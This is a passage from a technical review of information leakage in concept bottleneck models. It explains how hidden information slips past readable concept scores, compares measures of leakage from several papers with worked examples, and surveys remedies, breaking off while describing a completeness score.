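which is lowest at ε = b·p(1 − p)/λ. With p = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the best shift is 0.009 at λ = 1 and 0.0009 at λ = 10. It shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, and a head with large weights can still make use of a tiny difference. Even an extremely large λ only brings joint training close to sequential training, which leaks too.

### Representations richer than the concept

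A yes-or-no concept contains at most one bit, while a real number can contain far more. How easily training can use this extra capacity depends on whether the head receives probabilities or logits. Suppose the concept is true for an image and the encoder raises its logit from 5 to 10. The probability goes from 0.993 to 0.99995, and the concept error changes by less than 0.007. The head's input barely changes if it is a probability, but doubles if it is a logit. The encoder can therefore vary the logit between 5 and 10 to pass on information about the answer, with almost no increase in the loss even when λ is fairly large.

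Experiments support this. For any given dataset and λ, the lowest leakage Parisini and colleagues could reach was higher with logits than with probabilities, and raising λ reduced leakage less with logits. At low λ the two kinds of model leaked about equally, presumably because concept errors were penalized so lightly that the form of the score hardly mattered.

On the number table at λ = 5, a probability model had 99.3% concept accuracy and 99.0% answer accuracy, and a logit model had 99.5% and 99.1%. When given the true concepts, the probability model's head did as well as a head trained on them, but the logit model's head scored 30 points lower. Some of that gap may be due to scale, if the head was trained on large positive and negative logits and then received zeros and ones. But the change in scale alone doesn't always cause a gap, since a logit model trained on dSprites at the same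 λ showed none.

### Missing concepts

If the concept list lacks something the answer depends on, even perfect concept scores leave some answers wrong. The model can then gain more from leakage, while the penalty for it stays the same. Parisini and colleagues created this situation by deleting concepts from each dataset. They first trained heads on the true values of the remaining concepts to see how accurate a model could be without leakage.

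| Data | Concepts removed | Accuracy from the full list | Accuracy from the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number table | 1 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
| Birds | 90 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Skin lesions | 8 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

The accuracy in the first row can be checked by hand. The hidden numbers correlate slightly, so the two remaining signs agree in about 58% of cases. When they agree, the answer is certain. In the other 42%, the answer depends on the missing sign and a guess is right half the time, so overall accuracy is 79%.

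They then trained soft-score models at low, intermediate and high λ on all five datasets. The shorter list increased leakage in 14 of the 15 combinations. At low λ, the deletions barely reduced answer accuracy, because the encoder supplied the missing information through the remaining scores. At high λ, accuracy fell. So when the list is incomplete, a stronger concept penalty makes the model less accurate, and in these experiments it generally did not remove the leakage either.

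### A head too simple for the rule

Even a complete list is not enough if the head cannot compute the answer from it. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. A linear head can get at most three of the four cases right from the true values. The encoder is a deep network and can work out the answer itself, so it can adjust the scores until a linear head succeeds. In this constructed example, the head adds the two scores and answers "yes" if the sum is above 1.25:

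| First concept | Second concept | Correct answer | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.45 and 0.95 | 1.40 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 |

Every score rounds to the correct value and every answer is right. But if a user replaces the scores with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head is wrong in three of the four cases. The display would show a head that counts the two concepts equally. The part of the rule that makes the answer "no" when both are true is in the encoder, where nobody can read it.

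To test this cause, Parisini and colleagues added products of concepts to the rules of the three synthetic datasets but kept a linear head. This mismatch between the rules and the head increased leakage in 7 of 9 combinations of dataset and λ, and a high λ generally did not compensate for it. A linear head trained on the true concepts reached only 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes.

The 68.7% figure for the number table is puzzling. As printed, the modified rule amounts to "the third number is positive, and so is at least one of the first two", which a linear head can compute exactly with weights of 1, 1 and 2 and a cut-off of 2.5. Either the experiment used a different rule or the head's training failed, so the two image datasets are better evidence.

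This finding complicates the usual advice to keep the head linear so that people can read it. A simpler head makes the last step clearer but may move part of the reasoning into the encoder. Parisini and colleagues suggest training several heads on the true concepts before building the model. If a flexible head works well but a linear one doesn't, the linear head is the problem. If even very flexible heads fail, the list of concepts is probably incomplete.

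### Two vectors for each concept

Some architectures widen the channel on purpose. A concept embedding model gives the head a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score, which lets it approach the accuracy of an ordinary network even when the concept list is incomplete. It works in four steps:

1. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the input. One, c⁺, is meant to represent the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, as absent.
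2. The model computes a probability ĉ for the concept from the two vectors.
3. It mixes them in proportion to that probability: w = ĉ·c⁺ + (1 − ĉ)·c⁻.
4. The head receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts and predicts the answer.

The user sees ĉ, while the head receives w. The concept error applies only to ĉ, so the loss doesn't limit what else the vectors contain, as long as the model can still predict the concept from them. With the 16-number vectors that Parisini and colleagues used, the head of a bird model with 112 concepts receives 1,792 numbers.

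Suppose two birds of different species both have black wings and ĉ = 0.9, and each vector has only two numbers. For the first bird, c⁺ is (1, 3) and c⁻ is (−1, 1), so the head receives (0.8, 2.8). For the second, c⁺ is (1, −3) and c⁻ is (−1, 1), so the head receives (0.8, −2.6). The displayed score is the same for both, but the second number separates the species. Setting ĉ to its true value of 1 doesn't remove this difference, because the head then receives (1, 3) and (1, −3). In an ordinary bottleneck, the same correction would have made the two inputs identical.

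Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models depend heavily on this extra information. Across the models they trained, answer accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors contained about the answer but did not correlate with concept accuracy. They also cite earlier results on the bird data, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left answer accuracy essentially unchanged. This suggests that the answers did not depend mainly on the named concepts.

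Stronger concept supervision did not solve the problem. As λ rose, the displayed probabilities leaked less, as in ordinary bottlenecks, but each mixed vector contained more information about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues conclude that the leaked information moves from the probabilities into the vectors. The evidence for this is a little weaker than for ordinary bottlenecks. Estimates of mutual information depend on vector length, so the researchers could not subtract the information that the true concepts share. When concepts are correlated, a vector that represents its own concept better will also contain more information about the others, even without leakage.

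They also describe a new effect, alignment leakage. Training a concept embedding model includes simulated interventions. With a fixed probability, the true value replaces ĉ, so the head receives only c⁺ if the concept is present and only c⁻ if it is absent. The vector that matches the true state is called the aligned one. An encoder that can recognize black wings can put more information about the species into the aligned vector. When a user later corrects a wrong "black wings" score, the head receives the aligned vector and the answer improves, although the improvement may have little to do with wing color.

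Parisini and colleagues found that aligned vectors were more informative about the answer on the number table and bird datasets, but not on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesion dataset. Where the effect occurred, it was stronger with high λ and frequent practice interventions. The effect may explain part of why these models respond so well to corrections, so a good response to corrections is weak evidence that a concept embedding model uses its concepts as their names suggest.

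### Unnamed units and residual paths

Hybrid models keep one score per concept but add units without names next to them, and the head receives both. A residual path instead runs from the input, or from the encoder's internal features, straight to the answer, and the model adds its output to that of the concept head:

y = f(ĉ) + r(x)

With a linear head, the two designs are equivalent, because the weighted sum of the unnamed units is itself a term r(x). Both provide a side channel that can carry the missing information outside the named scores. The model can therefore predict without using its concepts, even if the named scores contain no extra information.

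The training loss often does not determine how much a model relies on its named concepts and how much on a side channel of unnamed units. Suppose black wings should add 2 points to a species' score, and an unnamed unit u also detects black wings. If ĉ is the model's score for the black-wings concept, then a·ĉ + (2 − a)·u gives the same prediction for any a. At a = 2 the model uses the named concept, and at a = 0 it ignores it, with the same concept error and answer error. Correcting the concept from 0 to 1 raises the species' score by a, which can be anywhere from 0 to the full 2 points. Training the concept head first and then freezing it makes the side channel more likely to learn only what the concepts leave unexplained. Whether a side channel does any harm depends on what information it carries, but Parisini and colleagues warn that a model that relies too much on side channels becomes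 equivalent to one trained without concepts.

### Concept lists from language models

Expert labels are expensive, so many recent models get their concepts from other AI systems. A language model lists attributes for each class. An image-text model such as CLIP then converts each image and attribute into vectors and scores the image by how close the two vectors are. Other versions ask a model whether the concept is present, or use an object detector that searches for whatever a phrase describes.

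These lists contain concepts that can't be seen in the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from three published lists for bird photographs, including "Loud, rasping voice", "A Mohs hardness of 10" and "A trackpad or mouse". A photograph has no sound, so a useful score for a bird's voice must contain some other information about the picture.

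The lists are also long. The expert list for the birds has 112 concepts, while the three generated ones have 370, 723 and at least 2,000. Length matters because even random concepts work well once there are about as many of them as the d numbers with which the image network summarizes a picture. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how the error shrinks on the way to that point. When a linear head on k random concept scores imitates a linear function of the summary with weights w, the squared error is on average at most

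v(1 − k/d)‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where v is the largest variance of the summary in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as random concepts are added and reaches zero at k = d. CLIP's image vectors commonly have 512 to 1,024 numbers, so a list of 2,000 phrases is easily long enough.

Srivastava and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where a random layer came close to the best accuracy once the head could use enough scores. They proposed limiting each class to an average of five concepts with nonzero weights. Random concepts then reached only 67.6% on CIFAR-10, against 88.6% for their model. But on birds, with an image network other than CLIP, random concepts still reached 68.9% under this limit, compared with 53.5% for an earlier model with named concepts and 75.8% for theirs. So even under this limit, fairly high accuracy is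 not evidence that the concept names mean anything.

The labeling method also puts information about an image's class into its concept labels before training begins. For each training image, the object detector searches only for the concepts listed for that image's class, and every other concept gets the label "absent". If "black wings" isn't on a species' list, all birds of that species are labeled as lacking black wings. A leakage score that took these labels as the true values would not detect this information.

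Debole and colleagues tested machine-made labels more directly by giving all the models the same expert-written concept names but labels from different sources. The tasks were to find a red pill-shaped object in synthetic pictures, classify celebrity portraits as male or female from other attributes, and identify the birds. However, the models in the comparison below differed in more than their labels. Those with machine labels had a penalty that kept the head to few concepts, which the model with expert labels lacked, and they used a different image encoder on the synthetic pictures and portraits. The study's leakage score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better learned concepts predict the answer than true ones do. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

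| Data | Source of labels | Answer F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic pictures | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Synthetic pictures | object detector | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Portraits | experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Portraits | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Portraits | object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
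| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | object detector | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The CLIP rows for the synthetic pictures and the portraits are the most worrying, because the answers are nearly perfect even though the concepts are poor. However, the concept figures should be read as comparisons. An AUC well below 0.5 normally means the scores rank images in the wrong order, and poor labels alone are unlikely to cause that.

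Models with machine labels did not always leak more. On the bird data, the model with expert labels leaked most. Debole and colleagues caution that a model with inaccurate answers automatically gets a low leakage score, which probably explains the 0.06 in the third row. The true concepts in the bird data also determine the species almost completely, which leaves less room for learned concepts to do better. Debole and colleagues found no direct correlation between label quality and leakage, though the models with machine labels consistently had less accurate concepts.

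### Language models with a concept layer

The same problems arise with text, on a larger scale. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier for reviews and news articles built around a layer of 208 to 476 concepts written by ChatGPT. A text-comparison model first scores how well each concept fits each training text. A "correction" step then sets the score to zero for any concept that ChatGPT wrote for a class other than the text's true class. A favorable review that complains about high prices gets a zero for "overpriced" if that concept belongs to the negative class. The step raised accuracy on all four datasets, including from 93.1% to 98.1% on restaurant and shop reviews. Some of that gain may come from cleaner labels, but the step also adds information about the correct class to the concept scores.

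Another result from Sun and colleagues suggests that a concept unit can contain information beyond the concept it is named after. When they removed the "overpriced" unit from the review model, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of those reviews as clearly complaining of high prices. Sun and colleagues take this as a success, but the other 564 reviews, or 21%, changed without a clear complaint about price. The separate model may have missed some complaints. If it didn't, the unit was also responding to something else, perhaps general dissatisfaction.

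To generate text, a model needs far more information than any practical list of concepts can provide. Sun and colleagues therefore built a hybrid on top of Llama 3, Meta's open language model with 8 billion parameters. Its last layers contain a few named units, such as "sports" or "business", and a group of unnamed ones. A linear layer uses both to predict the next word. Without further measures, training could send all the information through the unnamed units. The loss even penalizes the weights of the named units but not those of the unnamed ones.

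To counter this, Sun and colleagues trained an adversary, a small linear classifier, to predict the concept from the unnamed units. At the same time, they trained the unnamed units to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. To test the method, they set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text with the model, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept.

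| Training text | Named concepts | Concept accuracy without / with adversary | Text matches without / with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Restaurant and shop reviews | 2 | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| News | 4 | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

Without the adversary, the named units recognized the concepts just as well but had much less influence on the text. The 57% for film reviews is close to the 50% expected by chance. Again, the problem, here a side channel, could not be detected from concept accuracy. The adversary greatly increased the named units' control but did not make it complete. In a chatbot that Sun and colleagues trained with one unit for harmless replies and another for toxic ones, the concept layer detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, while the replies followed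 the units' settings about 91% of the time.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that a single readable point shows only one stage of a long computation, and proposes language models that pass through several. In a customer service system, for example, the amount of a refund would be an explicit value that a person or program could check before the system acts on it. A discrete value like this leaves less room for hidden information than a soft score. But Yang acknowledges that an opaque computation, such as a neural network, would still produce these values. The paper reports no measurements, so it's unknown how much of the work such a model would do at its readable points and how much in the networks around them.

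## How leakage is measured

Parisini and colleagues trained one pair of models on 3dshapes and another on the number table. Within each pair, the models had almost the same concept and answer accuracy, but their heads performed very differently when given the true concepts. The intervention score measures this difference, and is 0.000 and 0.674 for the two 3dshapes models and 0.000 and 0.301 for the two number-table models.

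### The intervention score

The intervention score compares two heads that both receive the true concepts c:

S_int = A(f*, c) − A(f, c)

Here A is answer accuracy, f is the head of the finished model, and f* is a new head trained on true concepts. On 3dshapes, f* gets every answer right, so a score of 0.674 means that f was right about 33% of the time. Comparing f with f* accounts for incomplete concept lists, since no head can predict more than the true concepts determine.

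A high intervention score is good evidence that the head was trained to use something other than the true concept values, but a score of 0 is much weaker evidence that the model is sound. In the constructed example where s₁ and s₂ are both scores for "black wings" and their difference gives the bird's sex, replacing both with the true wing color lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. But wing color is unrelated to sex, so a new head trained on it would also be right 50% of the time. The intervention score is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, a perfect result for a model that relies entirely on leakage. Reports of the score should also include the raw change in accuracy, which here is a loss of 50 points.

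Parisini and colleagues also found that the score does not work for concept embedding models, where corrections leave the leaked information in place. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a similar case on the bird data with only 22 concepts. One model had 22 named scores and 500 unnamed units, and its training penalized wrong answers after corrections. After several corrections, it was more accurate than an independently trained model with all 22 concepts corrected. The true concepts alone could not have supported that accuracy, so the model was probably using other information.

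### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

The other approach is to measure the information in the scores directly. Parisini and colleagues propose a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

The difference is how much more information about the answer the model's score ĉᵢ contains than the concept's true value cᵢ. Dividing by H(y), the entropy of the answer, expresses this as a fraction of the total information in the answer. The maximum sets negative results to 0. These occur when an encoder is so inaccurate that its score contains less information about the answer than the true value does.

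In the example, the bird's sex has an entropy of 1 bit, so the CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, and the model's average is 0.5. In larger models, the average can hide a high CTL for a single score. If one of 112 scores has a CTL of 1 and the others have 0, the average is 0.009.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies both measures to models that handle more than one type of data, and gives this formula:

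ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) · H(ĉⱼ))

The subtraction is needed because real concepts are often related. If most birds with black wings also have black tails, accurate scores for the two should share information, and only the excess counts as leakage. The square root puts the result on a common scale. Parisini and colleagues scale their version differently, so ICL figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. The entropy of a continuous score also depends on how finely one divides its range into bins.

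Both concepts in the example are wing color, so their true values share 1 bit. The scores s₁ and s₂ also share 1 bit, so the ICL is 0. The leaked information is about sex, which isn't on the concept list.

To validate the measures, Parisini and colleagues checked how well they track performance under intervention. The correlations for CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. A linear correlation of 0.49 accounts for about a quarter of the variation, and one of 0.84 for about 70%. CTL is therefore useful for ranking models trained on the same data, but on some datasets it leaves most of the difference between them unexplained. Part of the mismatch may come from the intervention score, since a model like the one in the example gets 0 on it despite a high CTL. The correlations also don't show how low CTL needs to be for a given use.

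Errors in the concept labels can look like leakage. Suppose two species are equally common, only one has black wings, and the encoder always gets the wing color right. If the annotators mislabel 10% of the birds at random, their labels give 0.53 bits of information about the species, while the encoder's score gives 1 bit. The CTL is then 0.47, although the encoder has learned only wing color.

### Information in the whole set of scores

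CTL examines one score at a time, so it doesn't detect information that the encoder has split between scores. To construct such a case, let r be 1 if the bird faces left and 0 if it faces right, with each equally likely whatever the bird's sex or wing color. Let q be 1 if exactly one of the statements "faces left" and "is male" is true. The two scores for "black wings" are now

t₁ = 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1r

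t₂ = 0.1 + 0.7c + 0.1q

The two scores are equal for a female, because q equals r, and differ by 0.1 for a male, because q and r differ. A head that responds to the size of the difference can always identify the sex. But t₁ contains only wing color and direction, and q alone is equally likely to be 1 for either sex. Both scores have a CTL of 0, and the ICL and intervention score are also 0.

A measure of all the scores together does detect this. It is the conditional mutual information

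I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where ĉ now stands for all the model's scores and c for all the true concepts. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts are known. The second is what remains once the scores are known too. In the split example, the first is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, both define leakage this way.

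This measure has a different weakness in that it must be 0 whenever the true concepts completely determine the answer, because H(y | c) is then 0, whatever the scores contain. It is therefore 0 in the earlier example with the rule "exactly one of two concepts is true", although each score there identified all four combinations of concepts. The table gives the results for the three constructed examples, with all combinations equally common.

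| Constructed example | Average CTL | ICL | Intervention score | Conditional mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from s₁ − s₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Sex split between t₁ and t₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Exactly one of two", linear head | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |

The last row has a 0.5 because the model's head gets one of the four cases right when given the true concepts, while the best linear head gets three. Anyone who checks only one of these columns will miss a problem in at least one of the three models.

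### Estimating the conditional information

Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from the true concepts and the model's scores. On separate test data, they average the negative logarithm of the probability that each classifier gives to the correct answer. If the classifier with only the concepts always gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, its average is 1 bit. If the classifier with the scores always gives it 80%, its average is 0.32 bits, and the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.68 bits. Overconfident classifiers would distort these figures, so they first adjust the probabilities to match how often the classifiers are right.

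The method was tested on synthetic data with controlled leakage. Each case had 500 or 2,500 random features. Of these, b influenced the concepts, and the rest leaked into the concept scores and influenced the answer. A larger b left fewer features to leak, so the leakage estimate was expected to fall as b increased. It did in nearly all configurations, which had 500 to 10,000 cases and 50 or 200 concepts. The steadiest classifier was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

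This is evidence that the estimates move in the right direction. It doesn't show how accurate any single estimate is, because the estimates were compared with an expected trend rather than a known number of bits. The scores also came from a formula instead of a trained encoder, although Makonnen and colleagues report that the measure behaved as expected in preliminary tests on jointly trained models.

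A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This happened because each estimate is the difference between two classifiers' errors, and either classifier can be poor. If the extra inputs worsen the predictions of the classifier that receives the scores, its error might rise from 1.00 to 1.05 bits, giving an estimate of −0.05. If the other classifier does not fully use the true concepts, the estimate is too high, because some information that the concepts already contained counts as leakage.

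Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees, which also show where the leakage occurs. They first train a tree to predict the answer from the true yes-or-no concepts. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, a group of cases that the tree doesn't divide any further. They then check whether a soft score can divide the group. If it splits a leaf L into L₁ and L₂, the leakage through that score is approximately

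H(y in L) − (|L₁|/|L|) · H(y in L₁) − (|L₂|/|L|) · H(y in L₂)

where |L| is the number of cases in L. Suppose that a leaf contains 100 black-winged birds, half of them male. The score s₁ is 0.8 for the females and 0.9 for the males, so a cut at 0.85 separates them perfectly. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, and the leakage is 1 bit. A user learns that the model is using something beyond wing color for black-winged birds, and which score it comes from.

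The method tests soft scores only for concepts that the tree has already used on the path to the leaf. Wing color doesn't help predict sex, so a tree may never split on it, and the method would not test s₁. A tree that searches for the best cut will also find some that work by chance. Ragkousis and Parbhoo guard against this by requiring new leaves to meet the original tree's minimum leaf size, which should remove many but not all chance splits in small groups.

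### Impurity scores

Earlier measures deal only with the relations between concepts. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), one trains a helper model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned scores. The helper yields a table of relevances, where Rᵢⱼ says how useful score i is for predicting concept j. A second helper does the same with the true concepts as its inputs. The form that Debole and colleagues use is

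OIS = (2/k) Σ |Rᵢⱼ − Rᵢⱼ(true)|²

where k is the number of concepts. The niche impurity score instead measures how well one can predict a concept from the scores outside its "niche", the group of scores most closely related to it.

Parisini and colleagues found faults in both scores, and some problems are clear from the definitions. The OIS squares the difference, so a concept score with too little information about a concept raises it as much as one with too much. A poor encoder and a leaky one can therefore get the same result. The OIS also doesn't use the answer, so it cannot detect that s₁ contains a bird's sex if sex isn't one of the concepts. The niche impurity score has no baseline from the true concepts. If birds with black tails nearly always have black wings, an accurate tail score will predict wing color, and the model will look impure without any leakage.

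The results of Debole and colleagues suggest that the OIS mostly followed concept accuracy. They tested five models on each of three datasets, and models with more accurate concepts generally had a lower OIS. The OIS stayed between 0.08 and 0.20, while the team's own leakage score, LEAK, ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. On the synthetic pictures, two models with LEAK scores of 0.81 and 0.14 had nearly the same OIS, at 0.15 and 0.16.

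### Other tests of what the scores add

To calculate LEAK, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k. Each time, the gap is the F1 of the classifier with learned scores minus the F1 of the one with true values. The result is

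LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / Σ (1 − F1_ℓ)

where F1_ℓ is the result from the true values. A few nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the answer badly, so a large gap early in the sequence is suspicious. The denominator is the largest possible total gap, and it makes the score sensitive to how good the true concepts are. If the average F1 rises from 0.80 with true values to 0.90 with learned scores, LEAK is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. A rise from 0.40 to 0.50 gives only 0.10/0.60 = 0.17.

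The individual gaps are more informative than the total because they show how leakage is distributed among the concepts. On the celebrity portraits, a model with expert labels had a LEAK of 0.41, and one that used CLIP scores directly had 0.42. The leakage was spread thinly over all the concepts in the CLIP model, but a few concepts, especially "big lips" and "bald", accounted for most of it in the model with expert labels. Debole and colleagues also point out that a linear classifier can miss nonlinearly encoded information. For example, the size of the difference between t₁ and t₂ gives the sex exactly, but no weighted sum of the two scores does.

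An older test works without true concept labels. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) removed concepts from models that classify 102 kinds of flowers. A model with less leakage should lose accuracy faster, because the remaining scores cannot supply the missing information. The experiment also included a linear model with random "concepts" for comparison. But the speed of the decline also depends on how much the concepts overlap. If a list contains both "black" and "dark color", removing one may reduce accuracy only slightly, even in a model that doesn't leak.

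In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) measure leakage by how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the model's decision, rather than by examining the concept scores. They call their metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution, the first to quantify leakage directly, though Ragkousis and Parbhoo had proposed a measure in bits the year before. It should catch a model that predicts a bird's sex from its wing color. It is less suited to detecting extra information in the score of a relevant concept, because that concept is supposed to influence the decision. The method also requires someone to decide which concepts are relevant to each class.

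### Labels, sample size and side channels

The measures differ in what an evaluator has to supply:

| Measure | True concept label for each image | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention score | yes | a new head trained on true concepts |
| CTL and ICL | yes | an estimator of mutual information |
| Conditional information, two classifiers | yes | two well-calibrated classifiers |
| Conditional information, trees | yes | a decision tree and a further tree for each leaf |
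| OIS | yes | two helper models |
| LEAK | yes | two linear classifiers for every list length |
| Concept removal | no | accuracy after each removal |
| Irrelevant Concept Contribution | depends on how one defines relevance | a judgment of which concepts matter |

True labels are the hardest requirement to meet. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that annotating a dataset for 50 concepts takes 50 times as much work as annotating it for one. Of the 123 papers they surveyed, all published since 2020, 72 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. One of the melanoma datasets has more reliable annotations but only 200 images. The researchers instead generate artificial data with exact labels, such as pictures of 7,680 robots that differ in nine body parts. This solves the labeling problem for research on the methods,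 but a hospital cannot use such data to measure how much its own model leaks.

Models with machine-written concept lists are especially hard to test because nobody has labeled the images for most of those concepts. Debole and colleagues gave every model the experts' list, so their results provide little evidence of how much the same models leak with the much longer lists they normally use.

Even with perfect labels, one can only estimate the mutual information from a limited number of images. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbor estimator. Roughly, it checks whether images with similar scores have the same answer more often than by chance. This works reasonably well if each concept has a single score and there are plenty of images. The bird test set has about 5,800 images of 200 species, or 29 per species, which is not many for estimating how a score varies between species.

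The problem is much worse when each concept is represented by a vector, because close neighbors become rare. If values are spread evenly over their range, a neighborhood that contains 1% of the images covers 1% of the range when each concept has one number. With 16 numbers per concept, a cube that contains 1% of the images has to cover 75% of the range in every dimension (0.01 to the power 1/16), so the images in it are hardly similar. Parisini and colleagues warn that their estimates are biased in high dimensions, and Espinosa Zarlenga notes that researchers can only estimate leakage in such representations or test for it indirectly. Leakage measurements are therefore least reliable for concept embedding models, which have the most room for leakage.

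A low CTL or ICL also doesn't show that the answer depends on the concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues obtained scores near zero for an energy-based concept model that predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The answer didn't have to pass through the concept scores, so there was little need for them to carry extra information.

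## Ways to reduce leakage, their cost, and the case for keeping some

Removing leakage makes a model less accurate whenever the leaked information was helping it predict correctly. The drop in accuracy depends mainly on the concept list. If the true concepts determine the answer and the head can compute it from them, a model can in principle be just as accurate without leakage. If the list is incomplete, as in the biopsy model that has no concept for whether the cancer has spread, developers must either accept lower accuracy or pass the missing information to the head another way.

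### Hard concepts and independent training

The most direct remedy combines independent training with rounding. The head learns from the annotators' yes-or-no values, so it never learns to use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9, and rounding removes that difference when the model runs. Makonnen and colleagues note that this reduces accuracy because the encoder and the head cannot adapt to each other during training.

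Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset to show this. Whenever the answer is 0, the cases where the concept is true look the same as the cases where it is false, so no encoder can distinguish them. An uncertain score therefore means the answer is probably 0, and a head trained on soft scores can learn this. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded ones.

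They recovered most of this loss with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, normally only during training. They left it on after training, ran the encoder many times, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. If 14 of 20 results round to 1 ("yes"), for example, the head receives 0.7. Accuracy on the dataset rose to 95.2%. In telling odd digits from even ones with two irrelevant concepts, accuracy stayed at 50.2%, which is chance. Averaging the unrounded scores instead gave 64.9% on the digits, so that version still leaked.

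The method did worse on a dataset where the two groups overlapped only slightly, reaching 59.5% compared with 99.5% for soft scores. The 95.2% result also counts as leakage by the usual definition, because the averaged score helps predict the answer even though the concept's true value does not. Lockhart and colleagues accept this leakage because it reflects real uncertainty about the concept.

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, described a hard model that keeps the uncertainty in another way. The head gives an answer for each possible combination of yes-or-no concepts, and the model averages these answers, weighted by how probable the encoder considers each combination:

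p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | c)

Suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.83, and the head gives a certain species a probability of 0.6 if the wings are black and 0.1 if they are not. The prediction is the weighted average, 0.83 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.1, or about 0.52. The soft score can only move the prediction between 0.1 and 0.6. If the task is instead to predict the bird's sex, and the head gives 50% whether or not the wings are black, the average is 50% for any score, so the encoder cannot use the score to reveal the sex.

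### Predicting concepts in sequence, with a side channel

Havasi and colleagues gave two reasons why hard models are less accurate than soft ones: the concept list is incomplete, and the encoder predicts each concept separately, so it can't express how concepts depend on one another. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws the two values independently, a quarter of the draws have both and a quarter have neither. A soft head can learn that two scores of 0.5 mean "one or the other", but a hard head receives the drawn values, including the impossible combinations.

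Their remedy for this is an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier values when it predicts the later ones:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · p(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) · …

Once the model has drawn "fur: yes", it can give scales a probability of 0. This is slower, because the model has to go through the whole list of concepts for every draw. Corrections also become harder. If a user sets "scales" to yes after the model has already drawn a value for fur, the model has to revise the earlier concept by giving more weight to the draws that made the user's value likely. Here, all the draws with fur get a weight of 0, so the model changes fur to no. According to Makonnen and colleagues, a later design avoids the slow sequence by learning one joint distribution for all the concepts.

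To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of L unnamed yes-or-no units. During training, the head receives the true concepts and the unnamed units, so training doesn't push the named scores to carry anything extra. The units can carry at most L bits, a much tighter limit than a side channel of real numbers would have.

A user can also switch the channel off. A small additional network learns to guess the unnamed units from the named concepts alone, and the model then uses these guesses in place of the values it got from the image. Comparing the two modes gives a completeness score:

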